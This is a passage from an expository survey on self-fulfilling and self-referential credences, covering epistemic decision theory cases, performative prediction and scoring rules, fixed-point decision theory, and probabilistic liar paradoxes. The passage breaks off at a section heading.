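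*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, connects logical induction with games between programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If a version with limited time doesn't find a proof, it doesn't cooperate, even when all other evidence suggests that the opponent will. The survey presents logical induction as one way to assign a credence to the opponent's cooperation in such cases.

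Meulemans and colleagues address the lack of a grain of truth by using reflective oracles to construct a universal predictor that belongs to its own hypothesis class. If the universe is also in that class, the predictor's total loss is at most the number of bits in the universe's shortest description, even when the universe contains agents that reason in the same way. But as MIRI notes of earlier agents built on reflective oracles, such models assume unlimited processing power, so their agents know every consequence of their beliefs, including the digits of π.

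## Credences that change the facts they are about

Even a forecaster with unlimited memory and processing power would have to deal with facts that depend on what she believes. In Alice's case, the credence that matched her chance of promotion, 1/2, also had the best expected Brier score. In most cases like hers, however, the credence that matches the chance is different from the one with the best expected score, and philosophers disagree about which is rational.

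### Matching the chance or minimising the error

Suppose confidence steadies a learner driver's hands a little. If his credence that he will pass his test is p, his chance of passing is 0.3 + 0.2p. His credence equals his chance when p = 0.3 + 0.2p, which gives a fixed point of p = 0.375.

If the chance is f, his expected Brier error has the same form as the weather forecaster's:

(f − p)² + f(1 − f)

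With f = 0.3 + 0.2p, the expected error is 0.3 − 0.4p + 0.6p², which is lowest at p = 1/3. His chance of passing is then about 0.367, and his expected error is 0.2333, compared with 0.2344 at the fixed point.

The first term is the squared gap between the credence and the chance. The second measures how unpredictable the result is, and it is largest when the chance is 1/2. The weather forecaster can reduce only the first term, but the driver can also reduce the second. If his credence is slightly below the fixed point, his chance moves further from 1/2, which lowers the second term by more than the small gap raises the first.

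The two standards differ much more in Greaves's Leap case. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his credence p that he will. Every credence is therefore a fixed point, so the first term is always zero and his expected error is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 1/2 and zero at 0 and 1. The fixed-point standard allows any credence, but the standard of lowest expected error requires Bob to be certain either that he will clear the chasm or that he will fall.

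Under either standard, the driver has to accept something odd. If his credence is 1/3, he knows that his chance is 0.367 and so that his credence is too low. If his credence is 0.375, he knows that a lower credence would have had a smaller expected error.

### Greaves's cases

*Epistemic decision theory* evaluates credences as options for an agent who wants only accuracy. Greaves considers several versions. On the evidential version, the agent weighs each outcome by its probability given that she adopts the credence. On the causal version, she considers only what adopting the credence would bring about. On the deliberational version, she starts with the causal calculation but also treats the credence she is leaning towards as evidence, and recalculates until she has no reason to change it.

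All three recommend 0 or 1 in Leap. Bob's credence causes his chance of success and he knows exactly how, so he learns nothing further by noticing which way he is leaning.

In Arrogance, a man wonders whether he is arrogant. He thinks that arrogant people tend to believe they are not. Given that he ends up with credence x that he is arrogant, the probability that he is arrogant is 1 − x. His opinion of himself is a sign of his character but has no effect on it. The evidential version gives 1/2, by the same algebra as in Promotion. On the causal version, his character is already fixed, so he should keep whatever credence he has. However, any credence except 1/2 is a sign that he should have a different one, so his credence could swing back and forth as Alice's did. On the deliberational version, he takes these signs into account and settles on 1/2.

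In the Embezzlement case, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has stolen funds. The colleague is very good at predicting her beliefs, and he may have tampered with some files that she has since read. The chance that he tampered with them equals the credence he predicted she would have in his guilt. Every statement in the files is true if he left them alone, but each has an even chance of being false if he tampered with them.

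Suppose the files contain ten statements. If Charlie is certain of his guilt, he has almost certainly tampered with the files, and she can do no better than a credence of 1/2 in each statement. Her total expected error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain of his innocence, her error about his guilt is 1, but the files are almost certainly intact and she can be right about all ten statements. On the evidential version, she should therefore believe him innocent. On the causal version, she should go on believing him guilty, because she cannot affect what he has already done. On the deliberational version, she should also go on believing him guilty, and she should treat her certainty as a sign of tampering and have a credence of 1/2 in each statement.

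In Imps, the effects of the agent's credence come later. Emily can see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2. If she matches her other credences to these chances, her total expected error is:

(1 − x)² + 10 · (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

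This is 2.5 if she believes her eyes and 1 if she is certain no child is there. Denying what she sees would cause the other ten children to come out, so all three versions recommend it.

| Case | Evidential version | Causal version | Deliberational version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Arrogance | 1/2 | The credence he already has | 1/2 |
| Embezzlement | Certain of innocence | Certain of guilt | Certain of guilt, with 1/2 for each statement |
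| Imps | Certain there is no child | Certain there is no child | Certain there is no child |

Greaves calls the children's offer an "epistemic bribe". With four children in the summerhouse, Emily's total expected error would be exactly 1 whatever credence she had. With five or more, taking the bribe would give her a lower total expected error than refusing it. The number needed may differ for another measure of accuracy, but Konek and Levinstein point out in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that one can construct a case like this for any measure.

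Greaves concludes that the deliberational version handles most of the cases well but that no version gives the intuitive answer in Imps. Most people think Emily would be irrational to deny that there is a child in front of her. But an agent who seeks accuracy by doing whatever can be expected to make her credences accurate overall will sometimes have to ignore her evidence on one question to gain accuracy on others. Greaves therefore suspects that the ordinary idea of rational belief is not about seeking accuracy in this sense.

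### Judging the state instead of the act

Konek and Levinstein think these cases conflate two kinds of evaluation. We can judge the event of coming to hold a credence by its effects, as we would an act, and we can judge the state of holding it by how well it fits the world as it is.

They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when the list has butter on it, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her record. Beliefs are like the detective's record. She could make a false record true by slipping butter into his basket, but that would not make her a better detective.

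Judging a credence as a state means holding fixed the chances that result from the agent's actual credence and asking which credence would fit them best. If the driver's credence is 1/3, his chance is 0.367, so a credence of 0.367 would fit better. Konek and Levinstein call an agent irrational if she prefers some other credal state to her own, or ought to prefer one given her evidence. The driver avoids this only at a credence of 0.375, Alice only at 1/2, and Bob at every credence. The account therefore amounts to a defence of the fixed-point standard, at least where the agent knows her own credences and how the chances depend on them.

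Suppose now that Emily has taken the bribe. She knows that all ten other children are certain to come out, so the best fit would be certainty that all eleven will be outside. She ought to prefer that state to her own. But if she became certain that the child in front of her is there, each of the others would come out with a chance of only 1/2. Being certain of all eleven would then give her a total expected error of 5, up from 1. Konek and Levinstein don't think this excuses her, because their account assesses whether an agent is in a bad state, not what she should do about it.

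This verdict requires an additional principle. An agent normally uses her own credences to estimate the error of a state. But after taking the bribe, Emily has credence 0 that there is a child in front of her, so she would estimate that her state has no error. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to use the chances she knows instead of her own credences where the two conflict. They acknowledge that this principle is not fully general. It would give the wrong answer if the imps rewarded her for having false credences about the chances themselves.

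They also argue that judging a credence by its effects is a practical matter, even for someone who wants nothing but accuracy. Building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary may also make your credences more accurate. They see no reason to treat the choice of a credence differently from the choice to read the diary, which nobody thinks epistemic rationality requires.

James Joyce had offered a similar reply in 2013. According to Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, he compared adopting a credence to taking a pill before Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if he predicted that you would leave a smaller prize in an open box. Causal decision theorists hold that you should take both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is in them. But they also hold that if someone offers you a pill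 before the prediction that will make you leave the smaller prize, you should take it. Taking the pill is rational, although the choice it leads to is not. In the same way, one could advise an agent to adopt a credence and still criticise her for having it.

### Evidence against accuracy

Carr replies that this separation fails in self-fulfilling cases. In her version of Leap, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. Before hearing this, your credence that you would succeed, given that the teacher's claim was true, was 1/2. By Bayes' rule, your credence should therefore be 1/2 now, but under both the causal and evidential versions of epistemic decision theory, it should be 0 or 1.

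When someone becomes certain that she will succeed, her certainty is not itself objectionable, and the only possible criticism is that she broke Bayes' rule to reach it. But on a theory that judges the change in belief by its accuracy, she should break the rule, so someone who holds that theory cannot also criticise her for doing so. The pill case is different because it involves two separate acts to judge, swallowing the pill and choosing a box.

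Carr gives three reasons to think the evidence allows a credence of 1/2. First, you might have learned from experience, or from a neuroscientist, that you tend to be unsure in situations like this one, and it would be strange if rationality required you to ignore that. Second, the teacher's information favours neither success nor failure, so a credence that favours neither seems at least permissible. Third, it would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

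Konek and Levinstein can agree with Carr about the handstand, since their account permits every credence, but they disagree with her about what makes a credence of 1/2 acceptable. The usual argument that a proper scoring rule rewards honesty holds the probability of the fact fixed while the credence varies. Carr points out that in the handstand case this means scoring a credence in worlds where nobody holds it. If your credence is 1/2, the calculation gives certainty of success an expected Brier error of 0.5, because it keeps the probability of failure at 1/2. Yet you know that if you were certain, you would succeed, so the error you would expect from being certain is 0. Carr concludes that such calculations assess abstract pairings of numbers with propositions, not anyone's mental state.

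She still prefers the rules based on these calculations, because they agree with Bayes' rule and with the evidence. But she thinks their defenders have to give up the claim that rational belief aims at accuracy, and so need another justification for the rules.

Konek and Levinstein try to keep the claim by distinguishing two ways of reaching accuracy. You could make sure your partner gets the birthday present she wants by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want them. That might produce a match more reliably than paying attention to what she wants, but in the wrong way. They think rational credences become accurate by conforming to the world rather than by changing the world to match them, so their rules are good means to accuracy "in the right way".

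Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, considers this reply inadequate. He imagines a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one that have the same market value today. The new car will lose value as soon as he buys it, because it will then be used. A car is not valuable *because of* how it came to have its price, but a trader who wants valuable cars should still consider how buying a car changes its price. Similarly, even if a credence has no value as a cause, someone who wants to acquire accurate credences should consider the effects of those credences.

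The car and the socks illustrate different aims. A trader wants to end up with something valuable and does not care how it got its value, whereas someone buying a present cares how the present comes to suit the recipient. If rational belief is like the present, then accuracy alone does not explain its rules, because it also matters whether the credence is fitted to the world or the world to the credence. Anyone who accepts this concedes much of what Carr says.

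Carr also describes a case that counts against the fixed-point standard. Suppose that whatever credence you have, the chance will differ from it by 0.5, except that a credence of 0.79 produces a chance of 0.79. The only fixed point is 0.79, but it is hard to believe that your evidence supports the claim to exactly that degree. Alice's 1/2 looks more reasonable partly because many people would choose it anyway if they had no evidence.

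Richard Pettigrew defends the standard of lowest expected error and accepts its consequence for Imps. As Marxen describes his view, people find the bribe unacceptable because they judge a credence by whether it fits the evidence. This test is much easier than calculating expected accuracy and nearly always gives the same answer. It goes wrong only when a credence affects its own accuracy, and Pettigrew thinks such cases are too bizarre and rare for this to matter.

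Marxen replies with a case that is not bizarre. Sony has to take a mathematics course that will go badly unless he does some unpleasant preparation. In his experience, he becomes very pessimistic about half the time, and otherwise he does such work. A credence of 1/2 that the course will go badly seems right, and its expected Brier error is 0.25. But if Sony were certain that the course would go badly, he would almost certainly not prepare, so it would almost certainly go badly and his expected error would be close to 0. By the standard of lowest expected error, a credence of 1/2 is therefore irrational for him.

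The case shows that self-fulfilling credences are part of ordinary life, which weakens Pettigrew's claim that they are rare. It is less clear that 1/2 is the rational alternative. Sony's credence of 1/2 makes sense as a forecast of his later mood. But if he knew that his credence would stay at 1/2, he would know that he was not going to be very pessimistic, so he should expect to prepare and do well, and 1/2 would not be a fixed point either. Handstand avoids this complication, though it is less clear in that case which credence the evidence supports.

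### Published forecasts

A published forecast can change an event even if the forecaster's private credence has no effect on it. Social scientists studied the effects of published forecasts long before philosophers debated cases involving imps. In 1954, Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a correct election forecast if voters react to it, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked the same question about public predictions in general.

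Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when a forecast shows her comfortably ahead. If the pollster publishes a share of p, she gets 0.85 − 0.5p. Publishing the private forecast of 60 per cent therefore reduces her share to 55 per cent, whereas if the pollster publishes 56.7 per cent, she gets that share. Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, showed that there is always a forecast that remains correct after publication if the public's reaction is continuous. This is Brouwer's theorem in one dimension, where a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right must meet the diagonal if it stays inside the square.

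The two standards agree in this example. Once the forecast is out, the vote share is fully determined, so the forecaster can reduce her error to zero, but only at a fixed point. The standards disagree in the learner driver's case because the result of his test is a matter of chance whatever he believes.

The argument shows that a correct public forecast exists, but the pollster can find it only if she knows how voters will react. If a forecast of victory attracts supporters, there may be several fixed points. The candidate might win at one and lose at another, in which case the pollster's choice of forecast would decide the result.

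In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues study the same feedback in machine learning. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would have lower error on the data that results from using it, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. For the driver, 0.375 is stable and 1/3 is optimal.

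Many organisations deal with changing data by retraining their models. Suppose a driving school publishes a forecast of the driver's chance, he believes it, and the school replaces the forecast with the chance that results. If the school starts from 0.8 and repeats this process, its next forecasts are 0.46, 0.392, 0.378 and 0.376, which approach the fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model when the measure of error is suitably well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. Alice's chance responds too strongly to her credence, so the same procedure makes her credence swing back and forth.

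Someone who pays for forecasts may want a fixed point, since that is the only forecast that the forecaster still believes after publishing it. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* that ordinary proper scoring rules do not generally reward reporting a fixed point. If the driving school were paid by the Brier score, it would publish 1/3 instead of the fixed point, 0.375. For events with two possible outcomes, however, some proper scoring rules bring the best report as close to a fixed point as one likes, provided there is a limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast.

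One rule that works for the driver awards a forecast of p the following score, where a higher score is better:

- e^(10p) · (1.1 − p) if he passes
- e^(10p) · (0.1 − p) if he fails

When the chance does not depend on the forecast, this rule rewards honesty, as the Brier score does. When the chance is 0.3 + 0.2p, the best forecast is 0.4, which makes the chance 0.38, a gap of 0.02 compared with 0.033 under the Brier score. Replacing 10 with 100 (and 1.1 and 0.1 with 1.01 and 0.01) reduces the gap to 0.002. The school can still gain by influencing the result, but as the exponent grows, the penalty for misreporting grows faster than that gain.

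Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can achieve this in general for events with more than two possible outcomes. A client who wants honest forecasts about a three-candidate election would therefore have to change something besides the scoring rule, such as who sees the forecast.

### Choosing among fixed points

Under the fixed-point standard, Bob may be certain either that he will clear the chasm or that he will fall. He presumably cares which happens. Abram Demski has described a decision theory in which an agent uses such preferences to choose between the permitted credences. Scott Garrabrant named it FixDT, short for "fixed-point decision theory".

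An ordinary agent starts with a probability distribution. An agent that follows FixDT starts with a *map* from distributions to distributions, which represents its view of what will happen if it believes various things. The learner driver's map takes a credence of p to 0.3 + 0.2p. A weather forecaster's map is constant. The agent then settles on a distribution p in accordance with two constraints:

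1. The *epistemic constraint* is that p must be a fixed point of the map b, so that b(p) = p.
2. The *instrumental constraint* is that p must have the highest expected utility of all the fixed points.

Bob would therefore become certain that he will clear the chasm. The learner driver would have a credence of 0.375 however much he wanted to pass, because his map has no other fixed point. Emily could not take the bribe, because a credence of 0 that there is a child in front of her is not a fixed point for someone who can see the child. In this theory, the epistemic constraint covers accuracy, and the instrumental constraint covers everything else the agent wants. Demski requires the map to be continuous, which guarantees that the agent can always satisfy the epistemic constraint.

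The theory does not need a separate notion of action. If a robot finds that its arm rises whenever it believes the arm will rise, and stays down whenever it believes the arm won't, the robot can move the arm by choosing what to believe.

Like ordinary hypotheses, these maps can be mixed in a weighted average, but the mixture can also combine partial pieces of knowledge. Suppose one map raises or lowers the probability that a lamp is on to 1/5 and otherwise changes as little as possible, while another rules out every case in which that lamp and a second lamp differ. A distribution in which both lamps are on with probability 1/5 and both are off with probability 4/5 is a fixed point of each map, and so of any mixture of the two, whatever their weights. (A mixture can also have less welcome fixed points. With equal weights, one of them has only the first lamp on with probability 0.1 and both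 lamps off with probability 0.9, which violates both requirements.)

The agent also has to learn which of its beliefs are self-fulfilling, and it seems able to do this for only some fixed points. Suppose the robot's arm rises with chance 3p² − 2p³, where p is its credence that the arm will rise. The fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. A robot that starts at 0.6 and keeps adjusting its credence to the resulting chance moves to 0.648, then 0.716, and on towards 1. If it starts at 0.4, it moves to 0.352, then 0.284, and on towards 0. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are *attracting*, because small errors shrink, and the one at 1/2 is *repelling*, because small errors grow.

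Demski explains the difference by imagining a market of traders like the one in logical induction. A trader who knows roughly where an attracting fixed point is can push the price towards it. The chance then moves further in that direction than the price did, so the trader profits on average and gains influence. A rough guess doesn't help at a repelling fixed point, because the chance moves away from that point. Even a trader who knows the exact point and has enough money to hold the price there makes no reliable profit, since every share then costs what it is worth on average. The trader's wealth rises and falls by luck, and Demski expects the trader to go broke eventually.

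Vanessa Kosoy gives an example in which the agent does learn what it controls. The agent observes two systems, each of which can be in one of two positions. It believes that it controls one of them and that the other behaves like a fair coin, but it does not know which is which. Suppose the systems are lamps A and B, and the lamp the agent controls is on 95 per cent of the time if the agent's credence that it will be on is above 0.6, and 5 per cent of the time if that credence is below 0.4, rising steadily in between. The agent gives equal weight to the two hypotheses about which lamp it controls.

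If the agent wants both lamps on, the best fixed point gives each a probability of 0.725, halfway between 0.95 and 0.5. If it actually controls A, then A will nearly always be on, while B will be on about half the time. Each time A is on and B is off, the odds that the agent controls A are multiplied by 19. After the first such observation, its credence that A will be on can be about 0.93 or about 0.07, whichever it prefers, while its credence for B stays at 0.5.

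The example depends on the lamp responding sharply. If it responded as gently as the robot's arm, the equal mixture of hypotheses would have only one fixed point, at 1/2 for each lamp. The agent would have a credence of 1/2 for each, both lamps would behave like fair coins, and the agent would never find out which one it controlled. So an attracting fixed point does not help an agent that does not yet give enough weight to the hypothesis that contains it.

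Kosoy sees nothing wrong with an agent that learns only the attracting fixed points. One critic of Demski's argument also doubts that missing the repelling ones is a serious loss. Some bizarre ritual might create a utopia without anyone ever finding out, and nobody considers this a defect in a theory of learning. The critic also suggests a way to find repelling points. If an agent's beliefs get pushed outwards everywhere on the edge of some region, continuity implies that the region contains a fixed point. The agent can try its best guess at the fixed point, see which way it gets pushed, and guess again.

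Demski answers that an agent obeying the epistemic constraint can try only points it already believes are fixed, so it can never confirm one it did not believe in. The critic replies that when the agent tries a true fixed point, any hypothesis implying that the point is not fixed will make a wrong prediction and lose influence. This would work if the agent could try the point. But suppose p is a fixed point, and one hypothesis implies this while its only rival implies the opposite. Then p is not a fixed point of any mixture of the two, so to test p the agent would have to hold a credence that is wrong according to its overall beliefs.

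## When no credence is consistent with itself

Alice could settle on a credence of 1/2 because her chance of promotion fell smoothly as her confidence rose. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives the boss a cruder rule. He promotes Alice if her credence that he will do so is below 1/2, and otherwise he does not. If x is her credence, her chance is:

- f(x) = 1 if x < 1/2
- f(x) = 0 if x ≥ 1/2

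A fixed point would have to be 0 or 1, since the chance never takes any other value. But a credence of 0 makes the chance 1, and a credence of 1 makes it 0, so no credence is a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because this map jumps at 1/2. FixDT rules out such maps.

Suppose a brain scanner replaces the boss and reads an agent's credence that a certain lamp will be on at noon. It turns the lamp on if that credence is below 1/2 and otherwise leaves it off. Even if the agent knows exactly how the device works and has unlimited time to think, any credence she chooses will be wrong by at least 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a friend with a similar scanner.

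A real scanner would make small errors. If its readings could be off by up to 0.001, the lamp's chance of being on might fall smoothly from 1 to 0 as her credence rose from 0.499 to 0.501, and there would be a fixed point in between. The problem therefore requires an exact reading, which would be hard to get from a brain scan. But a computer that stores its credences as digits could be wired directly to the lamp.

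The same structure appears in a sentence, L, that is true exactly when the agent's credence in L is below 1/2. L is called a *probabilistic liar*, after the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) argues that banning such sentences as meaningless would ban too much. Suppose Smith, a candidate for prime minister, remarks that he does not have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, his remark was partly about itself, but nobody could have known this from the words alone.

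One could instead divide credence into levels, so that credences at each level apply only to sentences about lower levels. But then nobody could say that Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something, because "something" covers sentences at every level. A ban also would not help with the lamp, because "the lamp will be on at noon" does not mention credences.

### Caie's argument for incoherence

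Credences are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability, so coherent credences in L and its negation add up to 1. Michael Caie argued in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) that an agent who wants accurate credences should have incoherent credences in L and its negation. The table gives the sum of the squared errors for several pairs of credences.

| Credence in L | Credence in not-L | Is L true? | Total squared error |
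|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes | 1.125 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | No | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.25 |

If the agent is coherent and has credence x in L, her total error is 2(1 − x)² when x is below 1/2 and 2x² otherwise. This is always at least 0.5. If she gives up coherence, she can have a credence of 1/2 in L and be certain that L is false, which lowers her error to 0.25. She cannot do better, because her credence in L is always at least 1/2 away from the truth.

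This seems to conflict with a well-known 1998 argument by James Joyce. He showed that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the facts are. For example, the coherent pair 0.25 and 0.75 has a smaller error than the pair 0.5 and 1 both if L is false (0.125 compared with 0.25) and if L is true (1.125 compared with 1.25). But this comparison holds the truth of L fixed while the credences vary. An agent who moved from 0.5 to 0.25 would make L true, and her error would rise from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie thinks she should assess each set of credences only in the world that would exist if she held them.

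Campbell-Moore shows that this standard requires more than incoherence. The sentence "L or 1 = 2" is obviously equivalent to L, yet the most accurate credences are 1/2 in L and 0 in "L or 1 = 2". Another example is a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is more than −1/4 and less than 1/2. Any credence from 0 to 1 in this sentence has a squared error of at least 1/4, but a credence of −1/4 has an error of only 1/16. One can rule out negative credences by insisting that credences lie between 0 and 1, but accuracy was supposed to explain such rules.

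Caie also argued against coherence on the ground that it conflicts with *introspection*, an agent's knowledge of her own credences. A coherent agent who always knew whether her credence in L was below 1/2 would also know whether L was true, so she would be certain of L exactly when her credence in it was below 1/2. But Caie's standard of accuracy also conflicts with introspection, so giving up coherence for that standard would not save introspection. Suppose a sentence M is true exactly when the agent's credence in M is at most 1/2. The most accurate credence in M is 1/2, which makes M true. The agent is then only half confident that her credence in M is at most 1/2, although it is.

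The recommended credences can also depend on the measure of error. Campbell-Moore constructs a sentence for which squared error is lowest with credences of 0.6 in the sentence and 0.2 in its negation, while absolute error is lowest with 0.5 and 0. A defender of Caie could dismiss this example because absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, but Campbell-Moore finds that the recommended credences can also differ between proper rules.

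The agent can also be made to lose money on bets. Suppose she will buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if L is true, at a price equal to her credence in L. If the price is below 50 cents, L is true, so a bookmaker who knows her credence buys a ticket from her and collects the dollar. If the price is 50 cents or more, L is false, so he sells her a worthless ticket. She loses at least 50 cents whatever her credence is. Campbell-Moore concludes that in such a case an agent should not bet in line with her credences.

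### The standpoint for judging accuracy

Campbell-Moore's main reply to Caie, following Konek and Levinstein, is that we should judge a credence as a state, not as an act. When the agent compares credences, she should therefore hold L's truth value fixed at whatever her current credences make it.

Suppose her credences are 1/3 in L and 2/3 in its negation. Then L is true, so credences of 1 and 0 look best to her. An agent with the incoherent credences that Caie recommends, 1/2 in L and 1 in its negation, can see that L is false, so she would prefer credences of 0 and 1.

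The agent could instead estimate errors in the usual way, weighting each possibility by her own credence in it. With a proper scoring rule, any coherent credences then look best to the agent who has them, including 1/3 and 2/3. Campbell-Moore objects that this test leaves out what the sentences are about. In her example, Sophie is certain both that a coin landed tails and that her own credence in heads is 1. Sophie's credences can be coherent and pass the test, although she is badly wrong about her own credence in heads. An agent who knows her credence in L knows whether L is true, and her estimates should use that knowledge.

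This reply removes Caie's reason for being incoherent, but it doesn't identify a credence the agent should have. If she keeps moving to whatever looks best, she goes from 1/3 to 1, then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Caie's standard at least gives an answer about L. Someone who thinks rationality must always leave an agent some permissible state may count this in the standard's favour, unless the agent's credence can be something other than a single number.

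### Credences that are not single numbers

Campbell-Moore adapts a theory of truth that Saul Kripke published in 1975 for the ordinary liar. The construction starts by allowing every sentence any credence from 0 to 1, then narrows the range wherever the facts already settled allow it. Arithmetic settles that 1 + 1 = 2, so that sentence gets a credence of 1. The sentence "the credence in 1 + 1 = 2 is at least 0.9" is then settled too, and also gets a credence of 1. The range for L never narrows, because it contains numbers on both sides of 1/2, so it is still 0 to 1 when the process reaches a stage that further steps leave unchanged.

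Another version represents an agent's state as a set of credences, such as the set containing 0 and 1. If the agent's credence in L were 0, L would be true, so the credence should be 1. If it were 1, L would be false, so the credence should be 0. Revising both members therefore gives the same set, which makes the set stable even though neither member is. *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021) uses this kind of account to find indeterminate states that do not undermine themselves, in several cases that philosophers have regarded as challenges for rationality.

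Introspection can be kept if it is stated carefully. Campbell-Moore proposes that if it is *true* that an agent's credence is at least some number, the agent should be certain that it is. In the case of L, it is neither true that the credence is at least 1/2 nor true that it is not, so the principle does not apply. But this approach gives up some ordinary laws. In the version with ranges, for example, the agent is not certain that L is either true or not true.

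Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that the agent should suspend judgement about L. She treats suspended judgement as a definite attitude, represented by imprecise credences, rather than the absence of one. This gives her a reason to relax the laws of probability in this case, but it also invites a *revenge problem*, a new puzzle about suspended judgement itself.

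The scanner shows how such a puzzle might arise. Suppose it turns the lamp on if the agent has a precise credence below 1/2 or if she suspends judgement. If she suspends judgement and knows it, she can work out that the lamp will be on. She then has no reason to keep suspending judgement, but becoming certain would turn the lamp off. Bowen responds to revenge problems by saying that the agent's attitude should be indeterminate, so that there is no fact about whether she suspends judgement. This is easier to accept when the puzzle is about a sentence than when it is about a lamp. The lamp will be either on or off at noon, so something definite about the agent must determine what the scanner does.

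### Introspection and reflection as laws

If the agent keeps precise, coherent credences, there must be limits on what she can believe about them. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) studies where those limits lie. Credence is *type-free* if it applies to sentences that mention that same credence, with no division into levels. The paper's basic system contains arithmetic, the usual laws of probability for finite combinations of sentences, and a rule that gives credence 1 to anything the system proves.

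These laws are consistent, but they become inconsistent if one adds the principle that an agent who is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it. The proof uses a sentence K that is true exactly when the agent's credence in K is not 1.

1. Suppose her credence in K is 1. By the new principle, she is certain that it is 1.
2. She is also certain that if her credence in K is 1, then K is false. She is therefore certain that K is false, so her credence in K is 0.
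3. This is a contradiction, so her credence in K is not 1.
4. That is exactly the condition for K to be true, so the system has proved K.
5. By the rule about proofs, her credence in K is 1, which contradicts step 3.

Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the proof uses introspection as an axiom, so the agent is certain of it. The proof leaves open whether an agent could satisfy introspection without being certain of it. They also show that one can consistently add the converse principle, that if an agent is certain that she is certain of something, then she is certain of it.

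The same-time version of the reflection principle also leads to a contradiction. It requires one's credence in a claim, conditional on that credence being r, to be r. Some philosophers have thought this too obvious to dispute. *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* (Schechter 2024) shows that a much weaker principle also leads to a paradox, so the problem is not just that the same-time version is too strong.

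Schechter's paradox concerns the credence that an ideally rational agent would have. The weak principle is that, for any claim A, the rational credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" is itself 0. This resembles G. E. Moore's observation that there is something wrong with believing "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Now let Z be a sentence that is true exactly when the rational credence in Z is 0. By the weak principle, the rational credence in "Z, and the rational credence in Z is 0" is 0. The second half of that conjunction is equivalent to Z, so the whole conjunction is too, and the rational credence in Z is therefore 0. But this proves that Z is true, and a rational agent should not have a credence of 0 in something that has a proof.

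Many responses to the ordinary liar reject some principle of classical logic, such as the principle that every sentence is either true or not true, or proof by contradiction. Schechter's argument uses neither. Its only logical principles are simple ones about "and". He considers several responses and thinks that each has a serious cost:

- Rejecting the weak principle would practically mean giving up on rational reflection principles altogether.
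- Holding that Z both does and does not have a rational credence of 0 would not deal with a related argument, which concludes that one should be certain of everything.
- If Z has no rational credence, then some apparently meaningful sentences have none.
- Dividing credence into levels would leave no credence function that behaves as expected for the whole language.
- One could deny that "Z and Z" is equivalent to Z, but few principles seem more obvious.

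### Approximate self-knowledge

Paul Christiano and colleagues, in the unpublished *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, let an agent know her credences to within any margin of error, but not exactly. If P is her credence function, their weakened reflection rule is that, for all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

Under this rule, the agent's credence in L has to be 1/2. If it were 0.4, she would be certain that it was between 0.3 and 0.45, and so certain that L was true. If it were 0.6, she would be certain that L was false. At exactly 1/2, she is certain that her credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower interval around 1/2. But she can still be unsure whether it is below 1/2, and so whether L is true. Christiano and colleagues use a theorem related to Brouwer's to prove that some coherent credence function satisfies the rule for every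 sentence at once.

The rule also allows the agent to have a credence in Schechter's Z, if we read Z as being about her own credence. Her credence in Z has to be 0, but she is certain that it is greater than 0 and smaller than any fraction one can name. In effect, she satisfies Schechter's weak principle for Z but is certain that she does not.

Her uncertainty about L is also peculiar. If her credence is below 1/2, it must fall short by more than 1/n for some whole number n. She has credence 1/2 that there is such an n, but for each particular n, she is certain that her credence does not fall short by that much. As Campbell-Moore notes, Christiano and colleagues' construction badly violates the *Gaifman condition*, which requires the credence that some number has a property to be the limit of the credences that one of the first n numbers has it. Cieśliński and colleagues run into a similar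 difficulty when they add a version of this condition to their laws. The resulting system proves that some number has a certain property while also disproving it for each particular number. They consider this almost as bad as a contradiction.

The approximate rule also works less well for the lamp than for a sentence that the agent considers once. If she faces the scanner every day and always has a credence of exactly 1/2, the lamp will never be on. After a hundred days she would have strong evidence that her credence was too high, but if she lowered it, the lamp would come on.

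### Prices that hover around the threshold

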